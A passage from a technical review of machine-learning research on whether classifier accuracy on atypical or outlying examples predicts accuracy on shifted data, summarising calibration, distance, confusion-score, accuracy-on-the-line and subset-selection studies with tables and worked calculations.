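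Wrong labels could produce the same fall in accuracy. Networks usually become less likely to output a wrong label as they improve, so a mislabelled image tends to have a falling profile. Choosing the images with the steepest falls would therefore favour any labelling errors that remained after filtering with CLIP. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation, however, because the pretrained networks improved on these images, and better pretrained networks should also become less likely to output wrong labels.

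CIFAR-10-Neg shows that a network can start to misclassify recognisable images while it improves overall. It doesn't show how common such images are, because it contains only the most extreme cases from a much larger collection. Kaplun and colleagues point out that these images can't be inherently too difficult for the networks, because weaker versions often classify them correctly. The weaker versions may have relied on a colour or texture that happened to suit the image, and the stronger ones may have replaced it with a rule that works better on most other images. The profile alone can't confirm this, because it records only whether the answers match the label.

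### Accuracy and overconfidence as atypicality rises

Atypical images are on average harder for networks, though some are easy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided test examples into five equal groups by density-based atypicality score. Accuracy fell from the most typical group to the most atypical.

They also compared accuracy with confidence, which is the probability the network gives to its chosen label. If a network is 90 per cent confident on each of 100 images and gets 80 right, it is overconfident by 10 points. The calibration error is the average size of this gap across bins of examples with similar confidence. The table gives it in percentage points.

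| Network and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the calibration error is in the most atypical fifth of images. If the gap between confidence and accuracy there is entirely overconfidence, the network classified at most 86 per cent of those images correctly, because confidence can't exceed 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, the figure for CIFAR-100 is at most 63 per cent. On ImageNet, the larger ResNet-152 had a higher calibration error than ResNet-18 in every atypicality group.

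Some of this relation could come from the measure itself. The atypicality score uses the network's own representation, so an image may get a high score because the network has failed to recognise it. However, the network should mostly have low confidence on such images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on atypical examples than on typical ones even at similar confidence. So if a network is 95 per cent confident about both a side view of an aeroplane and a less typical head-on view, it is more likely to be right about the side view. Measuring atypicality by distance to the five nearest training examples gave similar results.

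They also prove that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simple model. Each input x is a list of d random numbers centred on zero, its atypicality is ‖x‖²/2, and its label is +1 with probability

Pr[y = 1 | x] = 1/(1 + exp(−β · x))

A classifier estimates the weights β from n examples. When the true weights are small and there are many more examples than dimensions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows as the inputs become more atypical and as n gets smaller. Intuitively, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so an error in the weights changes the score more when the inputs are large. The proof of this result doesn't cover deep networks.

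Engineers often correct overconfidence after training by dividing a network's raw class scores by a single number, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident but doesn't change which label comes first. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that more atypical groups needed higher temperatures, so they made the correction depend on atypicality. On the most atypical fifth of CIFAR-10, a single temperature reduced the calibration error from 14.2 to 7.3 points, and the new method reduced it to 4.1. On the most atypical fifth of CIFAR-100, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 10.5 and 10.9 points.

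### Distance from the training set

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested several small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image in a network's last hidden layer. The further a test image was from the training set, the less likely the network was to label it correctly.

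The study was a reply to a 2021 argument that neural networks always extrapolate. In that argument, interpolation means that a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. On a line, the hull of the points 2 and 5 is everything from 2 to 5. With thousands of dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the hull, even if it is very close to a training point.

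Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer into a few and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all the test images lay inside the hull in these smaller spaces. With 16 numbers, about half did, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the effect of being inside the hull with the effect of distance from the training images. Distance was the better predictor of a correct answer. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it were likely to be classified correctly.

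The gap between the distances of correctly and incorrectly classified images was wider in more accurate networks. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that better networks represent new images closer to the training images, rather than extrapolating further. On this account, a network may classify a head-on aeroplane correctly because its last layer represents the picture much like more ordinary aeroplanes, even though the pixels look very different and a person would find the picture atypical.

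The fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers, didn't follow the main pattern for some ways of measuring distance. A short distance doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the nearest training images may belong to the wrong class. Measuring the distance only to images of the correct class avoids this problem, but that distance partly measures whether the network has already recognised the image.

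### Outliers that networks label correctly

Distance predicts accuracy on average, but a network can be right about images far from its training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, studied this with radar images of ten classes of object. They trained 50 copies of a small ResNet from different random starts on 806 simulated images, adding heavy random noise to the pixels during training. On the measured radar images used to choose the noise level, networks trained without noise got 11 to 26 per cent right, while those trained at the chosen level got 73 to 92 per cent right.

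To find outliers, the researchers took each image's representation from the last hidden layer and measured the distance to its nearest neighbour among noisy simulated images. They set the distance threshold to flag about 1 per cent of the noisy images. They then examined four of the 50 networks in detail, chosen to span the range of accuracy. The table gives the four networks' results on 1,345 simulated images without added noise and 1,345 measured images of the same kinds of object.

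| Test images | Network | Flagged as outliers | Accuracy on unflagged images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no noise | A | 66.2% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| | B | 92.0% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| | C | 48.3% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| | D | 90.6% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Measured | A | 30.2% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| | B | 30.3% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| | C | 15.8% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| | D | 32.1% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

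When the researchers also used the 10th or 100th nearest neighbour, the share of simulated images flagged ranged from about 45 to 94 per cent. Yet the networks labelled more than 90 per cent of the flagged images correctly, and network B did better on flagged images than on unflagged ones, though only 107 were unflagged. The outlier test measures how far an image is from the reference images in the network's representation, while the label depends on which side of the class boundaries the image falls. An outlier can therefore be well inside the region for its own class and get the right label.

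The simulated images are probably easier to recognise than the training images, since they differ mainly in having no noise. More importantly, 806 of the 1,345 are the originals of the noisy images used in training, so some of the correct answers may come from memorisation. Memorisation can't explain all of them. Network B had 1,238 flagged images, so at least 432 were not training originals. It made only about 103 errors on the whole flagged group. Even if all of those errors were on the 432 images, it would have classified 76 per cent of them correctly. The same calculation gives at least 80 per cent for network D.

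The measured images are a stronger test, because the networks trained only on simulated ones. All four networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones, so a flag in this dataset is a reason to trust an answer less. But they still classified 52 to 78 per cent of the flagged images correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten equally likely classes.

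Flags were misleading for comparing datasets, because the networks flagged far fewer measured images than simulated ones but classified the measured images less accurately. Flags were also a poor guide to which network was better. Across all 50 networks, the correlation between accuracy on the measured images and the share left unflagged was only 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection can't replace a test of accuracy.

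The networks were also tested on 114 measured images taken from a much higher angle, showing two of the ten classes. Network D flagged 95.6 per cent of these images as outliers and classified 80.7 per cent correctly, the highest of the four networks on both measures. Network A classified 26.3 per cent correctly. Across all 50 networks, accuracy ranged from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent and averaged 53.9 per cent.

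If errors on the 114 images were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be only about 5 points, so chance errors on individual images can't explain this range. Some of the networks must have been much better than others at the new angle, as Jordan found for shifted data. The shift may not be the only cause, because accuracy also varied more than expected on noisy simulated images, from 87.7 to 97.0 per cent. A researcher who had trained only one of these networks could have concluded, depending on which one, that this kind of network handles the new angle almost perfectly or that it fails completely.

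## Whether results on atypical examples predict accuracy on shifted data

Two networks can be equally accurate on ordinary test images but differ greatly once the data shift. An engineer choosing between them might reasonably try to predict this difference from their accuracy on atypical held-out images. For example, if a runway camera will mostly capture aeroplanes head-on, a network's accuracy on the few head-on aeroplanes in the test set should give some indication of its accuracy on the camera's images.

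A network with 95 per cent overall accuracy usually beats one with 70 per cent on typical, atypical and shifted pictures alike, so a correlation between atypical and shifted accuracy doesn't show that the first is a useful predictor of the second. Accuracy on atypical pictures is useful only if it predicts shifted accuracy better than overall accuracy does, or improves the prediction when combined with overall accuracy. The atypical pictures must also be held out from training, because networks classify nearly all their training pictures correctly.

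### Accuracy on the line

Overall in-distribution accuracy is hard to improve on as a predictor of accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line, a finding known as accuracy on the line.

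Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal distribution that has a fraction p of the distribution below it. On this scale, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

For CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, the slope a is 0.77. Suppose a network with 84.1 per cent in-distribution accuracy gets 69.1 per cent on the shifted data, which is 0.5 on the probit scale. A network with 97.7 per cent in-distribution accuracy is one probit unit higher in distribution, so the line predicts 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27 for it on the shifted data, or 89.8 per cent.

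The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted results that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
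| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 | 63 |

(For the wildlife cameras, the figures compare F1 scores, which combine missed animals and false alarms, instead of accuracies.)

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 also stayed on the CIFAR-10.2 line. This is surprising because Kaplun and colleagues found that, at a given overall accuracy, pretraining greatly changes which individual images a network gets right. These differences seem to average out over a large test set.

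Fits this close leave little variation for results on atypical pictures to explain. With an R² of 0.995, the line leaves 0.5 per cent of the variance unexplained. If shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the probit scale, the typical error is 0.7 × √0.005, or 0.05, which is about 1.4 percentage points for a network near 80 per cent. Part of that error is random variation between training runs, which no predictor could remove.

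Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Two classes have centres at μ and −μ in d dimensions, with random spread σ around each. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The shift moves the centre to kμ + cΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to gσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(k/g) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + c(θ · Δ) / (gσ‖θ‖)

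In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. The second term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier lies near a line with slope k/g. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction after looking at the classifiers.

The line also fits some real shifts poorly. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue slides, and the shifted slides come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95 per cent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent at the new hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the variation. On CIFAR-10 pictures with independent random noise in every pixel, R² was only 0.44, though it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the pictures. Accuracy on atypical examples could improve predictions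 most on shifts like these, where overall accuracy leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### The confusion score

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, used difficult pictures to predict shifted accuracy. They trained a group of ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and recorded every network's output on each test picture after each epoch. For M networks, the average probability that they give to class j at epoch t is

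pₜ(j) = (1/M) Σ fₜ⁽ⁱ⁾(j), summed over the networks i = 1, …, M

The uncertainty of this average is its entropy,

sₜ = −Σ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j), summed over the classes j

A picture's confusion score is the mean of sₜ over all epochs. Averaging matters because the entropy of a difficult picture fluctuates widely during training.

If every network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 1, the entropy of their average prediction is 0. If the average is half "aeroplane" and half "bird", the entropy is 0.69, and if all ten classes are equally likely, it is 2.30. Ten networks that each split their probability equally between two classes give the same 0.69 as five that put it all on one class and five that put it all on the other. The calculation uses no labels, so it also works on unlabelled shifted pictures.

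High scores went to grey-scale pictures, objects with unusual colours or backgrounds, and aeroplanes with neither wings nor tail visible. A head-on aeroplane would probably score high too. But not every atypical picture gets a high score. An aeroplane over the sea is unusual for its class, yet it can score low because the networks all classify it as a ship.

The table compares CIFAR-10 with three shifted test sets. Accuracies are averages over ten networks after 100 epochs. A picture counts as hard here if fewer than a third of 70 LeNets (small convolutional networks) label it correctly.

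| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy | Share of hard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% | 35.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% | 43.0% |

The shifted sets contain more confusing pictures, and networks are less accurate on them. However, CIFAR-10.1 has a slightly higher mean confusion score than CIFAR-10.2 and also slightly higher accuracy. The share of hard pictures follows accuracy exactly, but it can't be used to predict accuracy because calculating it requires the labels of the shifted data.

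### Predicting accuracy by reweighting

Şimşek and colleagues turn the scores into a prediction in three steps. They sort the pictures into groups by confusion score, measure a network's accuracy in each group on labelled in-distribution pictures, and average these accuracies using the groups' shares in the shifted data:

predicted shifted accuracy = Σ rᵢ aᵢ, summed over the groups i

Here aᵢ is the in-distribution accuracy in group i and rᵢ is that group's share of the shifted data. An invented case with three groups shows the arithmetic:

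| Confusion | Accuracy | In-distribution share | Shifted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 85% | 20% | 25% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 25% |

In-distribution accuracy is 0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.10 × 50 = 90.6 per cent. With the shifted shares, it is 0.50 × 98 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.25 × 50, or about 82.8 per cent. The network's accuracy on each kind of picture is unchanged, but its overall accuracy falls by nearly 8 points because the difficult kinds have become more common.

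The method can also distinguish between networks with the same overall accuracy. A second network that gets 99, 88 and 37 per cent in the three groups also has an overall accuracy of 90.6 per cent, but its predicted shifted accuracy is about 80.8 per cent. The two networks differ by 13 points on the confusing pictures and by 2 points in predicted accuracy on the shifted data. To be useful in practice, accuracy on atypical pictures would need to distinguish between networks in this way.

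The real experiment used 40 groups, each covering an equal range of scores. Şimşek and colleagues compared predicted and measured accuracy for 300 fully connected networks, 70 LeNets and 40 ResNets. The predictions reproduced the roughly linear relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. They were most accurate for CIFAR-10.1 and least for CINIC-10. The results are in a graph, without an average error in percentage points, so it is hard to say how much better or worse the method is than a fitted line.

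The predictions also depended on which training epochs the scores came from. Using only early epochs made the predicted accuracies too low, because the networks still had low confidence on easy pictures, and using only late epochs made them too high. Scores from epoch 5, when training accuracy had reached 91 per cent, predicted best. But Şimşek and colleagues could identify the best epoch only by comparing the predictions with the true shifted accuracies. An engineer without labelled shifted data would have to guess the best epoch or assume that epoch 5 also suits a new dataset.

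Reweighting can estimate how far accuracy will fall using only unlabelled pictures from the new source, whereas fitting the line requires testing at least a few models on labelled shifted data. However, reweighting may be no better than the line at ranking the networks.

There is some reason to doubt that it would rank them better. Şimşek and colleagues noticed that a network's accuracy on pictures with confusion score x roughly follows

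accuracy(x) = C^(α − 1) · e^(−αx)

where C is the number of classes and α is a single number for each network, larger for more complex ones. With ten classes, a network with α = 0.9 gets 79 per cent of pictures right at a score of 0 and 32 per cent at a score of 1. With α = 0.5, the figures are 32 and 19 per cent. Both networks are at 10 per cent, which is chance, at the highest possible score.

If this formula were exact, overall accuracy would determine α, and α would determine the accuracy in every group. Results on the confusing pictures would then give no information beyond overall accuracy. The formula also implies that networks differ least on the most confusing pictures, which makes those pictures a poor way to tell networks apart. Şimşek and colleagues call the pattern preliminary. Two networks with equal overall accuracy but very different results on confusing pictures, like those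 in the worked case, would be exceptions to it.

### Whether accuracy within a group carries over

Reweighting assumes that pictures with similar confusion scores are equally difficult wherever they come from. Let qᵢ be a group's in-distribution share and bᵢ the network's true accuracy on that group in the shifted data. The full drop in accuracy is

Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ) aᵢ + Σ rᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The first sum measures the effect of the change in shares, and the second measures the effect of accuracy changes within groups, which the method assumes are zero. Suppose that in the worked case the network's accuracies on the shifted data are 96, 80 and 42 per cent instead of 98, 85 and 50. Its overall accuracy on that data is then 78.5 per cent. The change in shares accounts for about 7.9 points of the 12.1-point drop, and the method misses the other 4.2.

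Şimşek and colleagues found that error rates on low-confusion pictures were close to those in the original test set, and that most of the extra mistakes were on high-confusion pictures. Low-confusion error rates still varied among the three shifted sets, with CINIC-10 the highest and CIFAR-10.1 the lowest. The predictions were also worst for CINIC-10 and best for CIFAR-10.1, as one would expect if changes within groups were making the predictions less accurate.

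A picture gets a low confusion score when the networks agree on its label, even if they are wrong. Some of the mistakes in the low-confusion group were cars labelled as trucks, so the networks may have been right and the labels wrong. Others came from spurious correlations. The networks classified aeroplanes over the sea as ships, dogs with pointed ears as cats, and birds with spread wings against a blue sky as aeroplanes. If a new source has more pictures like these, accuracy falls but the predicted accuracy doesn't.

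These three datasets are also a favourable case for the assumption, since all contain small photographs of the same ten classes. There is less reason to expect it to hold for foggy pictures, which might confuse the networks as much as clear ones do, but for a different reason. Şimşek and colleagues limit their claims to data with consistent labelling and sampling.

Reweighting also can't predict that a better network will do worse on shifted data unless that network already does worse on some in-distribution group. If it is more accurate on every group, its weighted average accuracy will be higher whatever the weights.

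### Shifted examples on which better models do worse

Such reversals are common inside shifted test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy is as low as possible. There are too many subsets to check one by one, so it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if their sum differs from the chosen size.

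Any search like this will find some negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. On such a subset, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do worse.

| Data | Shifted examples | Largest such subset | Share |
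|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about different groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from a different photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife from a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
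| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. Both figures can be true, even though the subset is more than three quarters of the data, because large gains on the other X-rays can outweigh small losses on the subset. If a better model loses 2 points on the subset but gains 5 points overall, it must gain about 28 points on the remaining 23 per cent. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble those in the subset would then be worse off with the model that looks better on both standard tests.

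Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in each have something recognisable in common. The evidence is best for the X-rays, where medical records were available. The subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices, and the share of images marked "Pleural Other" rose from 61 to 68 per cent. The balance between healthy and unhealthy patients hardly changed, so the result isn't just due to models guessing one of the two labels more often.

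For the other datasets, the main evidence is that searches for subsets of different sizes kept selecting overlapping examples. This shows that the search is stable, but not that the examples share a meaning. Salaudeen and colleagues found automatic descriptions of the subsets, such as "frost" and "motion blur", inconsistent. It is also unclear whether the images in CIFAR-10-Neg, on which Kaplun and colleagues' stronger networks did worse, share a meaning, since individual images with falling accuracy profiles can form a large group without having much else in common.

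The correlations changed in strength when the models used for selection and for testing came from different architecture families, but the overall conclusion held. Large vision-language models, which can classify pictures without training on the dataset in question, did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. These models may have seen the public datasets in training, so this doesn't prove that they are robust, but it suggests that a failing subset reflects what a group of models learned from particular training data and isn't a fixed property of the pictures.

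Two of the comparisons concern atypical examples. First, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the shifted examples that models misclassified most often. The correlation between accuracy on these and in-distribution accuracy was near zero and rarely clearly negative. If nearly every model fails on a group, the small differences between models are mostly noise, so accuracy on the hardest examples is a poor guide to which model is better. Second, they selected the shifted examples furthest from the in-distribution data, as measured in CLIP's representations. Accuracy on these often rose with in-distribution accuracy, in some cases more closely than accuracy on random examples did, and the selection missed the failing subsets.

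Neither difficulty nor distance from familiar data therefore identifies the examples on which better models do worse. OODSelect can find them only because it has the correct labels and the predictions of hundreds of models. An engineer who examined the hardest or most unusual images in advance would probably have missed them.

This evidence limits the scope of accuracy on the line but does not refute it. Accuracy on the line concerns average accuracy on a whole shifted test set, and it still holds for most of these sets when all the examples are included. In the conference proceedings abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write only that the positive correlation they studied "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of example, whereas an earlier version said "is often". The evidence also fits the theory from Miller and colleagues, in which the line depends on the shift not being chosen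 by looking at the models.

### Two grades of atypical object

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on objects that are hard to connect with their names because they are a minor part of the scene or have an unusual form. The pictures come from two collections of everyday scenes and two of city streets recorded for research on self-driving cars. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. Each model flagged a pair if the score was very low or another name matched the picture better. Pairs flagged by one model form the simpler group, with about 22,000 questions, and pairs flagged by both form the harder group, with about 18,000.

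For each pair, the researchers asked both whether the picture contained the object and whether it did not, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| InternVL2 | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 |
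| InternVL2.5 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |

Every model did much worse on the flagged pairs. Lin and colleagues say that every model's accuracy falls from ordinary pairs to the simpler group and again to the harder group, but Qwen2.5-VL scored 4 points higher on the harder group than on the simpler one.

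The table also gives a rough test of whether one kind of result predicts another. Across the ten models, accuracy on ordinary pairs has a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the simpler group but only 0.23 with accuracy on the harder group. The correlation between accuracy on the two flagged groups is 0.04. For these models, accuracy on the simpler group was therefore no better than accuracy on ordinary pairs at predicting accuracy on the harder group. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, because the 95 per cent interval for the 0.23 runs from about −0.5 to 0.75.

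A change of prompt gives a cleaner comparison, since the model itself stays the same. Lin and colleagues repeated the questions with a request to work through the information step by step. For three of the models, accuracy changed by these numbers of points:

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +3.3 | −2.4 | +9.9 |
| InternVL2 | +2.3 | −2.7 | +10.2 |
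| InternVL2.5 | −1.2 | −2.5 | +8.6 |

Accuracy moved in opposite directions on the two atypical groups and changed little on ordinary pairs. A researcher who had only the simpler group would have concluded that the new prompt reduced accuracy on unusual objects. The pattern isn't general, because most of the other models gained little or did worse overall with the new prompt. But it shows that accuracy can change differently from one atypical group to another, even when the same scores were used to choose both.

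*OODBench* is weaker evidence about shifts. Lin and colleagues give a statistical argument that the flagged pairs lie outside the training data of current models, but the pictures come from well-known public datasets and are unusual in the object's role or shape. The pairs may be better described as atypical than shifted. The benchmark also depends on the scoring models, although replacing them changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most about 2 points. The ten models are no longer among the strongest available.

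### Whether one shifted test set predicts another

If unusual examples revealed a general ability to cope with new data, a network that did unexpectedly well on one shifted test set should also do unexpectedly well on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this with two families of language model, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI (MNLI) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it repeatedly during training on the original dataset and seven others.

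Two of the other datasets, HANS and ANLI, resemble collections of atypical examples. HANS contains sentences on which superficial cues, such as shared words, lead to the wrong answer. The examples in ANLI were collected in several rounds, each aimed at finding ones that existing models misclassified.

Boglioni and colleagues first removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy. For each shifted dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts accuracy on d from in-distribution accuracy s. The residual at checkpoint t is

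e_d(t) = (accuracy on d at t) − f_d(s(t))

Suppose a checkpoint's in-distribution accuracy predicts that the checkpoint will get 70 per cent on one shifted dataset and 60 per cent on another, but it gets 74 and 57 per cent. Its residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. The partial correlation between two datasets is the correlation between their residuals over all checkpoints. It is positive if checkpoints that do better than expected on one dataset also tend to do so on the other.

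The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The partial correlation between two datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models did not give stronger or more regular results. Training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no clear difference either. Once overall accuracy is known, results on one shifted test set are therefore a poor predictor of results on others, at least for these models. A group of atypical in-distribution examples is unlikely to be a much better predictor for every shift.

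Some of the inconsistency may be noise. Chance is 50 per cent on these tasks, and several models scored close to that on some datasets. The largest OPT model, for example, got 86.0 per cent on MNLI after training on SNLI but 49.7 per cent on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share many words. When a model's accuracy is near chance, its residuals are mostly random, so they can't correlate strongly with anything. The checkpoints also came from only three training runs for each setting, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are not independent. The study covers one task, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the test data was in the models' original training data.

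The result doesn't contradict the work on dataset cartography, in which training on examples whose predictions varied across epochs improved accuracy on shifted data. Training on a set of examples can help even if accuracy on them is a poor predictor of accuracy on shifted data.

### Predictors that don't single out atypical examples

Other methods predict accuracy on shifted data from a whole unlabelled dataset. One uses agreement between models and requires no scores for individual examples. Şimşek and colleagues discuss a 2021 finding that the share of test examples on which networks from two training runs disagree is close to the test error. If two networks disagree on 12 per cent of unlabelled pictures, the predicted error is 12 per cent.

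Agreement between two networks is misleading when both give the same wrong answer, and Şimşek and colleagues expect it to do badly on CINIC-10 for that reason. Their confusion score is built from the same kind of agreement, so it also misses shared mistakes. Reweighting partly corrects for this, because it measures how often networks are wrong on low-confusion pictures in the labelled in-distribution data. If shared mistakes become more common after the shift, agreement and reweighting both overestimate accuracy.

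A second 2021 study, also discussed by Şimşek and colleagues, compared many possible predictors of shifted accuracy. The best were in-distribution accuracy and the mean entropy of a network's predictions on the shifted data. Mean entropy averages a network's uncertainty on all the pictures into one number. Reweighting keeps the groups separate, which should help when accuracy doesn't fall steadily with uncertainty, but Şimşek and colleagues give no figures for how much it helps.

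Predictors based on distances between representations have done less well in the studies considered here. Distance-based outlier flags were a poor guide to accuracy for the radar networks that Rainey and colleagues trained. Salaudeen and colleagues found that selection by CLIP distance also failed to locate the examples on which better models do worse. These are only two uses of distance, and other geometric measures may work better.

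### What a direct test requires

None of these studies tests whether accuracy on atypical in-distribution examples predicts accuracy on shifted data when overall accuracy is held fixed. Şimşek and colleagues use such examples in their estimator but don't compare its predictions with those from overall accuracy alone. Salaudeen and colleagues select their examples from the shifted data. Boglioni and colleagues hold in-distribution accuracy fixed but compare shifted datasets with one another.

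Their method would need only a small change. Researchers could fit

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(overall accuracy) + c · Φ⁻¹(atypical accuracy) + b

on some networks and check on others whether including the second term makes the predictions more accurate. They would have to choose the atypical pictures without using the tested networks' answers, and check the labels.

Luck would seriously distort a comparison based on only one run of each network. If a network has a 50 per cent chance of correctly classifying each of 1,000 atypical pictures, its accuracy on them varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If the real differences between networks with the same overall accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 point, less than 30 per cent of the variance in the measured accuracies reflects those differences. Averaging ten runs of each network raises this to about 80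 per cent.

A test of whether results on atypical examples predict accuracy on shifted data should compare networks that differ in architecture, data augmentation or pretraining. Repeating one training procedure would not provide enough variety, because Jordan's long-trained networks were almost equally accurate on in-distribution data. The test should also use different kinds of shift, including cases such as Camelyon17, where networks with the same in-distribution accuracy can score anywhere from chance to nearly perfect on data from a new hospital.
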